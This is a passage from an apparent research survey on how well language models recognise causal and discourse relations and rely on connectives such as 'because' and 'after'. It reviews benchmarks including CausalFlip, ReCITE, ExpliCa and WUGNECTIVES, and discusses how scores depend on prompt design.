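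A model could still learn that the answer to the first question form is always no, so the researchers added events with the answers reversed. For example, more typing practice does cause faster typing during city budget week, and city budget week causes neither.

One question from each pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get the test question wrong. The pairs covered three causal structures: a confounder, where one event causes the other two; a chain, where the first event causes the second and the second causes the third; and a collider, where two events each cause the third. All the scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model.

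| Training on CausalFlip | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers and reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone hardly helped. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on similar wording, but if it had simply copied answers from similar questions, it would have scored close to zero, not slightly above half. It seems more likely that the model learned very little from the answers.

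Training on written reasoning steps helped much more. To test whether the models depended on the exact wording of the steps, the researchers put an irrelevant passage in front of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps, and by 9.2 points for the one whose steps they had gradually removed.

Only the first row of the table is a zero-shot result, and it comes from a model with 3 billion parameters. CausalFlip is well designed, but its results don't yet show how strong models perform. Its questions also contain no story, so answering them requires prior knowledge, such as that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams.

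### Reconstructing diagrams from academic papers

The newest results for leading models come from ReCITE, a benchmark that Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* It uses 292 open-access academic papers, each with a diagram of causes and effects. The diagrams average 25 factors and 37 causal links. The researchers removed each diagram and any explicit references to it, then asked the models to reconstruct it from the text. The prompt gave the number of factors to include but no worked examples.

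A different model, DeepSeek v3.2, scored the answers, because the same factor can have several names. The table below shows four of the ten results, with precision and recall for the causal links in the last two columns.

| Model | Overall F1 | Link precision | Link recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 |
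| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 |

The top three models were among the strongest available in late 2025, though newer ones have since replaced them. Most of the links they proposed were valid, but they missed much of what was in the diagrams.

One paper, on livelihoods in the Qinba Mountains in China, includes the sentence "Land and climate are the fundamental conditions for agricultural production", and then mentions sunshine, rain and farmland. In the diagram, all three affect total grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rain in its reasoning but left rain and sunshine out of its answer. It linked farmland to cash crops instead of grain.

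Saklad and colleagues also sorted the papers by explicitness, meaning the share of the diagram's factors that the text mentions or implies, not its use of words like "because". For every model, F1 fell by about half between the most and the least explicit texts. The least explicit papers leave out more of the factors entirely, so even a perfect reader might not be able to reconstruct the diagram. The drop therefore reflects missing information as well as weakness at inferring unstated causes.

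To separate causal reasoning from finding the factors, the researchers gave the models the names of all the factors and asked only for the links. Claude Opus 4.5 still got an F1 of only 0.551. The researchers conclude that causal reasoning is the main difficulty. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the full task, because this version used exact matching instead of the judge.

Links that didn't match the diagram may still have been reasonable. About 85% to 90% of the links the models proposed had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched a link in the diagram. A paper's authors choose which causes to draw, and another expert might have chosen differently. The models reversed the direction of under 1.1% of the matched links. So the best models could find plausible causes in a long text and get their direction right, but were much worse at recovering the particular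 set of causes in the diagram.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models can talk about causes without being able to reason about them. They start from a limit on what anyone can learn by observation alone.

Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. This pattern is equally consistent with chocolate producing laureates and with wealth explaining both. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. That requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. The causal hierarchy theorem formally states that observations of a system can't by themselves determine what would happen if someone changed it.

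A language model that only observes text can still answer causal questions correctly, because texts contain causal claims. A scientist could work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures at different altitudes, while a model can learn the same fact from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting such facts. That would also explain their mistakes, since they learn false claims the same way as true ones.

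The argument explains high COPA scores well, because people have often written about causes like a hammer landing on a foot. The argument also fits the lower scores on unfamiliar questions.

The best reply is that the source of a causal fact doesn't matter much. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others, and few have measured temperatures at different altitudes. Zečević and colleagues partly concede this. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right causal fact, whether or not it discovered the fact itself. But they reserve "understanding" for learning from the measurements, a much stricter standard than we apply to people who learn by reading.

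The theorem also doesn't apply directly to reading, because it is about inferring causes from observations alone. A story about a man who kicks a door supplies much of the missing information by describing what he did and what happened next. Experiments are needed to test whether a model can use that information.

Chi and colleagues similarly argue that models predict each word from the words before it, but the order of words often differs from the order of causes. This is true, and the experiment with numbered events shows that this mismatch can mislead a model in training. But people also hear sentences one word at a time, and a model answering a question about a passage can use all of it, because the entire passage comes before the answer.

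### The case for real ability

Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan made the best-known case for the other side in 2023. Joshi and colleagues summarize that paper as finding that GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on a range of tasks, including identifying causal relationships, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and deciding whether one event was a necessary or sufficient cause of another. According to Gao and colleagues, a model in one of the tests identified the direction of cause and effect in 97% of 583 pairs.

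Gao and colleagues object that all 583 pairs were causal, so the benchmark didn't test whether the model could tell if a relationship existed. This is a serious omission, because GPT-4 often accepted false causes in their own tests. Many of the relationships could also have been described in the training data, and the score can't separate recall from inference.

Defenders of the models can reply that knowing which of two things causes the other is part of causal understanding, even if the knowledge comes from books, and that models can learn more than a list of facts from text. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lampinen and others trained models from scratch, so the models had no causal facts to recall. The models learned strategies that worked on causal structures they had never seen. This shows that a system trained to predict text can in principle learn such strategies, but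 not that commercial chat models learned them from ordinary writing.

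## How much do models depend on words such as "because" and "after"?

Models name a relation far more accurately when a connective such as "because" marks it, and much of that gain can come from the word alone. On tests that word matching can't solve, small open models often do little better than guessing. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, picked the right connective for at most 78% of sentence pairs in one such test. Few of these tests have been run on the stronger models released since.

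### What a connective gives away

A connective alone is often enough to identify the relation between two sentences. Liu, Wan and Strube (2024), in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, cite a 2009 classifier that used only the connectives and got more than 90% of explicit relations right. ChatGPT's best F1 was 84.7 on explicit relations and 36.1 on implicit ones, so its explicit score could depend heavily on connectives.

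Some connectives, such as "since" and "while", are ambiguous. "While" marks time in "While Ana slept, the phone rang" and contrast in "While Ana likes tea, Ben prefers coffee." A reader has to decide from the events described, and sometimes those don't make the meaning clear.

Connectives aren't always obvious. "And" is a connective when it joins two clauses, but not when it joins two nouns, as in "bread and butter". *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) asked models to put brackets around every connective in a sentence, if it had any. Without worked examples, GPT-5 scored 47.0% on the English sentences, no better than the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 47.2%.

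### Why deleting a connective changes the question

Deleting "because" and asking the model again may not show whether it depends on the word, since the remaining text may no longer express the same relation.

In 2002, Marcu and Echihabi proposed creating training data automatically by collecting sentences with unambiguous connectives, labeling each one by its connective, and then deleting the connective to imitate an implicit relation. Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, found that classifiers trained on such examples did poorly on sentences that never had a connective. This happened largely regardless of the type of classifier, so they suspected the data, because deleting the connective might have changed the meaning.

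Liu and colleagues tested that suspicion on the Penn Discourse Treebank. They deleted the connectives from 100 explicit examples and had two trained students label the relations that remained. In 37 cases, the students chose a different relation from the original. In one example, a bank's stock plummets, and "then" the management recommends suspending dividend payments. Without "then", the suspension reads like the reason for the plunge, so the sequence becomes an explanation and the order of events is reversed. Deleting "then" from "Max fell. Then John pushed him" has a similar effect.

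In another example, a company's officers decide to sell a business after Japanese competitors have taken a dominant share of the market. If "after" is removed, either "after" or "because" would fit. Some other examples no longer had a clear relation.

Ordinary disagreement may account for some of the 37 changes, since annotators also differ on complete sentences. But a larger check gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the arguments alone and compared its predictions with and without the connective. About 30% of its predictions changed on explicit examples, compared with only about 5% on implicit ones, for which the treebank's annotators had supplied a connective. That makes sense if writers mostly leave out connectives that readers don't need.

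Deleting a word such as "because" can change the relation between two sentences, so a model that then changes its answer may be right. A fair deletion test needs people to label the shortened text first. Chan and colleagues instead compared scores on examples with and without such words, which avoids this problem but compares different sentences.

The same caution applies to a deletion study from October 2026, *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*. Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters to label relations in Japanese dialogues in which one *Minecraft* player tells another what to build. They then removed connectives and sentence-final particles, which are short words that show a speaker's attitude. Removing *demo* ("but") made the models much worse at finding contrasts, while removing most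 of the other words made little difference.

Contrasts make up only 68 of the 5,824 relations in the test, so removing "but" can barely affect the overall score. Without the word, some of the 68 may no longer be contrasts. The models relied mainly on the labels of earlier relations in the dialogue, not on the content of the earlier messages. This probably works because building games repeat the same steps, such as an instruction, an action and an acknowledgment. A model can therefore depend little on connectives and still depend on another surface cue.

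These were trained models, so the finding may not apply to prompted ones. GPT-5.5, prompted without examples, had an average F1 of 0.41 on the same Japanese dialogues, compared with 0.79 for the trained models.

### Four connectives for the same two events

A better design keeps the events fixed and varies the connective. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) starts with 600 pairs of short English sentences, each sentence describing one event. In a third of the pairs, one event causes the other. In another third, one event only comes before the other, and in the rest, the events share a topic but have no causal or temporal link.

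The researchers joined each pair with four connectives, in both orders, which gives 600 × 4 × 2 = 4,800 sentences.

| Connective | Relation | Order of telling |
|---|---|---|
| so | Cause | Iconic: the cause comes first |
| because | Cause | Anti-iconic: the effect comes first |
| then | Time | Iconic: the earlier event comes first |
| after | Time | Anti-iconic: the later event comes first |

Fifteen native English speakers rated each of the 4,800 sentences from 1 to 10 for how acceptable the connective was. For each pair in each order, the connective with the highest average rating became the gold label. If no connective scored above 6 and the average was below 5, the pair counted as unrelated. The accuracy figures below are for the remaining 848 ordered pairs, which had a causal or temporal answer. Guessing would get 25% right, and always answering "then" would get 31%.

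Miliani and colleagues also tried to remove other clues. They avoided verbs such as "cause" and "result", and repeated names instead of using pronouns. They measured how strongly the words in the two sentences are associated in a large collection of web text and found no significant difference between the causal, temporal and unrelated groups, so a model can't separate the groups just by noticing that two words often appear together. They also checked how often the verbs occur with each connective and found no clear pattern that would favor one answer.

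### One item worked through

The table shows how each connective would relate one pair of sentences, "Martina has less chance of getting the flu" and "Martina has been vaccinated".

| Connective | Lower risk mentioned first | Vaccination mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| because | Right: the vaccination lowers the risk | Wrong: the lower risk leads to the vaccination |
| so | Wrong: the lower risk leads to the vaccination | Right: the vaccination lowers the risk |
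| after | Right about the order, silent about the cause | Wrong about the order |
| then | Wrong about the order | Right about the order, silent about the cause |

Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues, who later translated the dataset, give "because" as the correct answer when the sentence mentions the lower risk first (*LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, 2025). A model can't find this answer just from knowing that vaccination and flu are linked, because the link is the same in all eight sentences. It has to know which event leads to the other and which connective expresses that in the given order.

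Accuracy counts "after" and "so" as equally wrong, but a model that picks "after" has the events in the right order and leaves out the cause, while a model that picks "so" reverses cause and effect.

### GPT-4o on ExpliCa

The researchers tested seven models between November 2024 and January 2025, using three kinds of prompt. In the rating prompt, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 10, as people had done. In the fill-in prompt, it chose the missing connective from a list, and in the multiple-choice prompt it answered with a letter. The researchers ran each prompt both with unrestricted output and with a tool that allowed only valid answers. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy without worked examples, overall and for each correct connective.

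| Prompt | All | so | then | because | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 69% | 78% | 72% | 72% | 52% |
| Rating, valid answers only | 77% | 86% | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| Fill-in | 55% | 16% | 49% | 83% | 76% |
| Multiple choice | 54% | 42% | 62% | 72% | 36% |
| Multiple choice, valid answers only | 63% | 51% | 77% | 81% | 30% |

With one example per connective, the rating prompt reached 78%, the best result of any model in the study.

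Miliani and colleagues conclude that models do best when the cause comes before the effect (iconic order), as in the "so" items. GPT-4o's ratings support this, but its results on the other prompts show the reverse, and "so" was by far its worst connective on the fill-in prompt. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since the version printed in the paper lists "thus" among the choices, although the worked examples use "so".

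The order in which events are told still affects models in other tests. The newer models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested did worse on flashbacks than on events told in order. *Burn After Reading* (2025), a study of models that read text alongside a sequence of images, reports that models did better on statements with "before" and "then" than on those with "after" and "earlier". Statements with "before" and "then" mention the events in the order the images show them.

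### When a sequence looks like a cause

GPT-4o's typical mistake on ExpliCa was to treat a temporal relation as a causal one. It usually kept the order of events right, choosing "so" where people preferred "then". In an example from the prompts, "James took the phone, then James called Clara", taking the phone comes before the call and makes it possible, but isn't the reason for it.

People, too, sometimes read a sequence as a cause. In the ratings that Bondielli and colleagues tabulate, people preferred "so" or "because" for 48 (12%) of the 400 ordered pairs written to be purely temporal, and "then" or "after" for 36 of the 400 causal pairs. The gold label is whichever connective has the highest average rating, even by a small margin, so some of GPT-4o's errors may be close calls.

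Readers also seem to need less help with causes. In the French reading study *From implicit to explicit*, *puis* ("then") helped readers more than the vaguer *et* ("and") with temporal relations, but *donc* ("so") had no such advantage over *et* with causal ones. A bias toward causes is therefore not unique to models, although GPT-4o fell short of the standard set by the people who rated ExpliCa.

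The four words given to the model are everyday ones, and for each scored pair one of them fits the events better than the others. These mistakes therefore can't come from unfamiliar labels, which may explain some errors on the Penn Discourse Treebank. They must come from matching the word to the events or from the way the model has to answer.

The answer format matters, mostly for smaller models. On the multiple-choice prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 0% when it could answer freely and 29% when it was restricted to valid letters. Zero is far below chance, so the free answers must have been unusable. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to explain by format, because its accuracy stayed below 80% even when every answer was valid.

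GPT-4o also accepted some connectives that people rejected. A pair counted as unrelated only if no connective had an average human rating above 6, but GPT-4o rated many of the sentences that joined these pairs near the top of the scale.

### Letting probabilities choose the connective

A researcher can also test a model without asking it anything, by measuring how unexpected each version of a sentence is to it. For a text of n words (strictly, tokens), where the model gives each word a probability p based on the words before it:

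perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the last word were less expected, with a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would rise to about 4.2.

Miliani and colleagues computed the perplexity of all four versions of each ordered pair and took the connective in the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. The connective contributes its own probability to the perplexity and also changes the probability of the words that follow. After "Martina has less chance of getting the flu, because", a model should find "Martina has been vaccinated" fairly likely, but much less likely if "so" replaces "because".

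This was possible only for the open models, since OpenAI's interface doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. The table compares the results with the rating prompt, without worked examples and with free answers.

| Model | Rating prompt, all | Perplexity, all | Perplexity, "so" items | Perplexity, "after" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 19% | 66% | 85% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 65% | 89% | 15% |
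| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 65% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 62% | 93% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 59% | 83% | 32% |

Perplexity beat the rating prompt for all five models. The gap was largest for Falcon because its ratings favored "after" almost regardless of the sentences. Its ratings scored 19%, exactly what always answering "after" would give.

The researchers interpret this as a gap between competence, meaning what a model has learned about language, and performance, meaning how well it answers questions. The "after" items complicate that reading, because the perplexity method got only 19% of them right on average, which is below guessing. One possible reason is that "after" is a less usual way to join two full sentences in this order, so the method avoids it whatever the events are. In that case, part of the success on "so" items may come from a preference for "so" whatever the events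 are. In the frequency checks, accuracy stayed about the same for common and rare combinations of verbs and connectives, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The advantage also disappeared as models grew. For the Qwen2.5 models, with worked examples in the rating prompt, the results were:

| Parameters | Rating prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27% | 46% |
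| 1.5 billion | 30% | 47% |
| 3 billion | 35% | 54% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 59% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 58% |

Prompted accuracy rose with every increase in model size, while the perplexity-based score stopped improving and then fell slightly. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the prompted score was higher. Miliani and colleagues suggest that small models already have much of the relevant knowledge but need to be larger to use it when answering. A low prompted score from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

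*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap in yes-or-no questions. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recover the direction of a causal relation in cases where the model's answer failed to express it. When the causal wording changed but the relation stayed the same, words such as "cause" were neither necessary nor sufficient for the probe to accept a direction.

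Bondielli and colleagues tested 20 models on the Italian version, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and none reached 70%. Perplexity again gave better results than prompting for almost every model that allowed the comparison. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, came close to the GPT models.

They report that the same GPT model scored about 20 points lower in Italian than in English. They suggest that this shows limited causal reasoning, since the task had not changed, but the two tests differed in some details. The Italian test used only the multiple-choice prompt, one of GPT-4o's weaker formats in English. The Italian score also seems to include all 1,200 ordered pairs, 400 of which were written to be unrelated. For those pairs, the "correct" connective is only the one that people disliked least.

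### Swapping connectives around invented words

In ExpliCa, a model can use what it knows about vaccines to choose the connective. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse in *WUGNECTIVES*. They gave models the connective and asked what it implies about things that don't exist. For example, if a speaker prefers wugs to daxes, the rest of the sentence shows whether wugs are leafy vegetables.

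| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? |
|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |

Swapping "because" for "although" reverses the answer with the rest of the item unchanged, so a model that ignored the connective would get half of these items wrong. Other items test whether a model can tell from "for example" that one invented thing is a kind of another, or which of two invented festivals started first. The full set combines 740 sentences with 12 question wordings, for 8,880 items. The 17 models were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters.

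Thirteen of the 17 models beat chance by at least five points on causal connectives, but all 17 were at chance on concessive ones such as "although". The models weren't consistently reading "although" as "because", since they would then have got nearly every concessive item wrong. But several scored below chance on some sentences that began with "although" or "even though", which that misreading would produce.

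The best model overall was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It scored above 75% on causal connectives and 82% on those that introduce an example, but it too was at chance on concession. The comparison slightly favors it because it could reason before answering, while the researchers read the other models' answers directly from their probabilities.

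Near-synonyms gave different results, averaging 63% for "for example" and 53% for "for instance". How often a connective appears in a large body of web text didn't predict how well models understood it.

On the festival items, a model can seem to understand connectives by relying on order of mention. Always naming the festival mentioned first would be right 92.5% of the time when the connective, such as "before" or "then", means that the first argument's event came earlier, but only 56.4% of the time with connectives such as "after" and "once". A high score on the "before" group is therefore weak evidence of understanding, though Brubaker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models used this strategy.

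To check whether the sentences were too hard, the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones, which had not happened with the invented words. The larger models' advantage seems to come from knowing that mangos are fruits, not from understanding "because" any better. Scores on concessive connectives improved least, and the smaller models still had trouble with them.

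The expected answers assume that someone who says "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" thinks Austin has no tall buildings. The speaker might only think it has fewer. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by choosing properties that a thing either has or lacks, but they acknowledge that few properties are so clear-cut. Disagreement over such cases might explain some errors on "although", but it is unlikely to explain chance-level scores across so many models.

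The result extends an older one from *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), which found that models of the time could predict connectives in ordinary text reasonably well but did not use the subtler cues that should guide the choice. Connectives do seem to help where the meaning is already clear from real-world knowledge. Brubaker and colleagues cite a 2024 study, DiSQ, in which models understood discourse relations better when the text included connectives.

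### Putting the missing connective back

If connectives make relations easier to recognize, a system might do better on implicit relations by first guessing the missing connective, as the annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank did. In *Annotation-Inspired Implicit Discourse Relation Classification with Auxiliary Discourse Connective Generation*, Liu and Strube (2023) trained a model to generate a connective and then classify the relation from the arguments and that connective. The model beat a range of other systems on three benchmarks.

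Other systems give a model the two arguments followed by a sentence to complete, "The conjunction between Arg1 and Arg2 is ___". A fixed table converts the predicted word into a relation, such as "but" into Comparison, so the model doesn't need the treebank's label names.

Zero-shot models are worse at supplying a missing connective. In DiscoTrack, GPT-5 gave the expected answer for 21.2% of the English items, or 24.4% with worked examples. For "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", the expected connective is "in order", and for some pairs the right answer is that no connective fits. GPT-4o mini scored almost the same as GPT-5, and the much older mT0-XL scored 18.6%, so the task doesn't separate strong models from weak ones well. Several connectives often suit the same gap, and a model that chose "so" where the annotators chose "therefore" would have understood the relation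 but missed the expected answer.

*Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (2025) uses a prompt that lists 28 connectives, from "because" to "this illustrates that", and asks the model for the probability of each one. The model can therefore treat a pair of sentences as partly a reason and partly a sequence.

In *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, Wang and Wu (2026) added explanations to a trained system that predicts the missing connective. They gave Qwen-long, a large language model, about 15,000 treebank examples with their correct labels and had it explain why each label was right. A much smaller system then learned to predict the relation and write a similar explanation.

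On the 1,046 test items, sorted into the four top-level classes, learning to explain raised accuracy from 71.80% to 73.14%, or about 14 items, and macro-F1 from 66.87 to 68.01. In one of those items, a speaker says that Friday would have been too late to think about something, and that they had to think about it ahead of time. The system without explanations chose Comparison, possibly because both sentences contain "think about", while the one with explanations correctly chose Contingency. Wang and Wu list ChatGPT at 50.24% on the same test.

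The system's accuracy fell considerably when it wrote the explanation first and used it to choose a relation, instead of choosing the relation first. Without a label to explain, it often wrote inconsistent explanations, which misled the classifier.

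## How much do the results depend on the prompt?

In 2023, two teams gave the same version of ChatGPT the same 111 game chats with different prompts. It scored 4.4 out of 100 for links and relations in one team's test and 25.3 in the other's. On implicit discourse relations, two of three redesigned prompts made GPT-4 worse, and the third barely helped. A low score can come from the wording, the model or both, and testing only one prompt isn't enough to tell which.

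### Choices that can move a score

An evaluator has to decide how to name and define the labels, whether to ask one question or several, how much text to show, which examples to include, what order to put things in, and what form the answer should take.

How a prompt defines a relation can change what counts as a right answer. *Logic Sketch Prompting (LSP)* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a sentence says that a drug caused an effect. The simple zero-shot prompt required an explicit causal phrase, such as "caused by" or "induced". Many sentences instead express the cause as a sequence, with wording like "he developed a rash after taking the drug", so a model that followed the prompt would reject them. A prompt that also checked for such time phrases did better with Gemma, Mistral and Llama models.

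A prompt can use connectives to replace or explain technical labels, which helped ChatGPT when Chan and colleagues tried it. But a word like "however" fits both Contrast and Concession, so a poorly chosen connective can mislead the model.

Context can help too, as the background passages did with the questions about 2024 news.

The order of the two arguments matters too. Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim (2025), in *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, asked Claude Opus 4.0 to choose among 17 relations for about 4,000 pairs of text in 16 languages. Its accuracy fell from 40.9% with the arguments in their original order to 31.9% when the researchers swapped arguments so that the relation always ran in the same direction. Models trained on swapped pairs lost less than one point. The researchers suggest that language models do better with the natural flow of a text, but swapping can also change the meaning, as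 with "Max fell" and "John pushed him".

The order of the answer options can also matter, because a model that favors the first option scores higher when the right answer comes first.

Including examples in the prompt can help or hurt. Claude Opus 4.0 did no better with four examples than with none, and eight examples lowered its accuracy to 34.7%. The researchers suspected that eight was too many. But six of the eight came from the labels that had been hardest for the model, so the choice of examples may have caused the drop.

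GPT-5.5 did much better when Tomisaki and colleagues put whole annotated dialogues in the prompt as examples. Its average F1 on their Japanese *Minecraft* dialogues rose from 0.41 with no examples to 0.60 with one and 0.72 with four. About a quarter of that gain came from a single relation, Narration, whose F1 rose from 0 to 0.68, probably because GPT-5.5 learned from the examples how the annotators used that label.

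Four examples helped one model with 8 billion parameters much less, raising its score from 0.24 to 0.33. Another model of that size fell from 0.22 to 0.09, perhaps because the four dialogues made the prompt longer than the model's configured limit of 8,192 tokens.

The format of the prompt can matter even for simple time relations. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models notice that a deadline has already passed. Changing the format without changing the meaning lowered accuracy by 30 to 60 points.

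### Splitting one hard question into easier ones

In *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) suspected that choosing among 14 abstract labels at once was too hard. In December 2023, they tested GPT-4 on 1,463 implicit relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0, comparing a plain multiple-choice question with three ways of splitting the choice. The multiple-choice question paired each label with one or two connectives, such as "consequently / therefore" for Cause.

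| Prompt | Questions per item | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 | 36.8% | 26.1 |
| Write a connective, then choose from a short list | 2 | 15.5% | 6.0 |
| Yes or no for each label, then multiple choice | 15 | 30.7% | 19.7 |
| Check question for each label, then multiple choice | 15 | 37.0% | 25.8 |
| Always answering Cause | 0 | 27.8% | 3.0 |
| Most accurate trained model listed | | 67.8% | 52.2 |

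The best of the new prompts beat the plain question by two items out of 1,463, and it cost about 15 times as much to run.

The two-question prompt copied the method that crowd workers had used to build DiscoGeM. GPT-4 wrote a connective and then chose from a list of connectives that depended on what it had written. For the pair "You build up a lot of tension" and "Working at a terminal all the day", the list was "in short", "for the reason that" and "also". People without training in linguistics can do this, but GPT-4 did worse than a program that always answers Cause.

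Yung and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, ChatGPT can't infer relations from connectives alone. They also found that it could name the treebank's relations without seeing a list, so its training data probably included texts about them. This prompt never mentioned the labels, so GPT-4 couldn't use that knowledge. In this design, a poor first word can also keep the right answer off the second list.

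The yes-or-no prompt asked about each label separately, with a definition and two examples. GPT-4 answered no too often, rejecting the correct label for nearly half of the items and all 14 labels for about a tenth of the items. It then chose among the labels it had accepted, so a correct label it had rejected was usually lost.

The check questions were about the content of the sentences and did not name the label. For Cause, the question was which argument gives the reason for the other, with "None" as an option. This time GPT-4 accepted too many labels, keeping an average of 7.7 of the 14. These included a correct one 89% of the time, but choosing among them was almost as hard as the original choice. When a correct label was available, GPT-4 picked correctly only about 41% of the time.

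Splitting the task postponed the hard part, choosing between labels that overlap. With the multiple-choice prompt, GPT-4 correctly labeled only about one of the 96 Concession items, and when it answered Contrast, it was right 14% of the time. The check questions barely changed either figure. The treebank's annotators had used a rule to separate the two labels, and a model can't work out that rule from the sentences.

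People disagree about implicit relations too. Yung and colleagues cite studies that put agreement between expert annotators at 0.47 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On DiscoGeM, where an item can have several correct labels, GPT-4's average F1 per item was 50.6 when it could give several answers, using the check questions alone, and 35.3 when it gave a single multiple-choice answer. Crowd workers scored 58 against experts on part of the dataset. Requiring one answer therefore hides some of what GPT-4 got right. This can't explain most of the gap on the treebank, though, because trained models reach 68% against the same labels.

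Yung and colleagues conclude that zero-shot and few-shot prompting can't yet solve the task. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they tested mainly one model, ran each prompt once and used one set of templates. They acknowledge that other wordings might give different results. Their prompts also showed only the two arguments. One example in the paper pairs "We've got a product" with "If you want it, you can get it", and it's hard to say how those sentences relate without the rest of the source article.

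Changing the model seems to have mattered more than changing the prompt. GPT-3.5 had scored 20.3% on a similar multiple-choice question that used 11 labels from the older version of the treebank.

### The same ChatGPT on group chats

In *Uncovering the Potential of ChatGPT for Discourse Analysis in Dialogue*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of ChatGPT that Chan and colleagues also used, on STAC and Molweni. Their prompt described the task, numbered the messages and asked for each link as two message numbers and a relation. The table compares the zero-shot F1 scores from the two studies with those of a program that links every message to the one before it and labels every link with the most common relation.

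| Test | Chan and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, links only | 20.0 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| STAC, links and relations | 4.4 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| Molweni, links only | 28.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Molweni, links and relations | 5.4 | 23.9 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time to see which parts mattered. When ChatGPT itself rewrote the task description, the STAC score for links and relations fell only from 25.3 to 23.8. Removing the message numbers lowered it to 21.5, because ChatGPT then skipped some messages.

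Changing the output format caused the largest drop. When ChatGPT had to return a grid with a row and a column for every message, its score fell to 12.5, and it got the size of the grid wrong 65% of the time. DeepSeek made a similar error three years later, when it miscounted symbols in its timeline grids.

None of these changes brought the score anywhere near 4.4, so the two studies must also differ in some other way, perhaps through another difference in the prompts or in how each team processed the replies. Fan and colleagues, for example, replaced any relation that wasn't on the list with a random one that was. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because their two runs on STAC differed by only a point or two.

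The higher score is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In one STAC game, a player offers sheep for wood, clay or ore. A second player writes "i can trade wood", and a third has none left and says sorry. The first player then asks "1 sheep for 1 wood?", which the annotators linked to the offer of wood. ChatGPT linked it to "sorry", the message before it. ChatGPT linked every message after the first to the previous one, which got six of the ten links right, four of them with the right relation.

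Across both datasets, ChatGPT found almost no links between messages that weren't next to each other. The better prompt got it to return usable links, but it still didn't identify who was replying to whom.

This may be why prompting helped here and not on the treebank. A model writing out a whole graph can make many errors unrelated to the conversation, and a clearer format prevents some of them. GPT-4 had little trouble with the multiple-choice format, so Yung and colleagues had fewer such errors to fix.

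### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that a prompt tests both whether a model has learned a distinction and whether it can report on it. For example, a researcher can measure the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported perfectly on itself would give the same probabilities both ways, but a real model may not.

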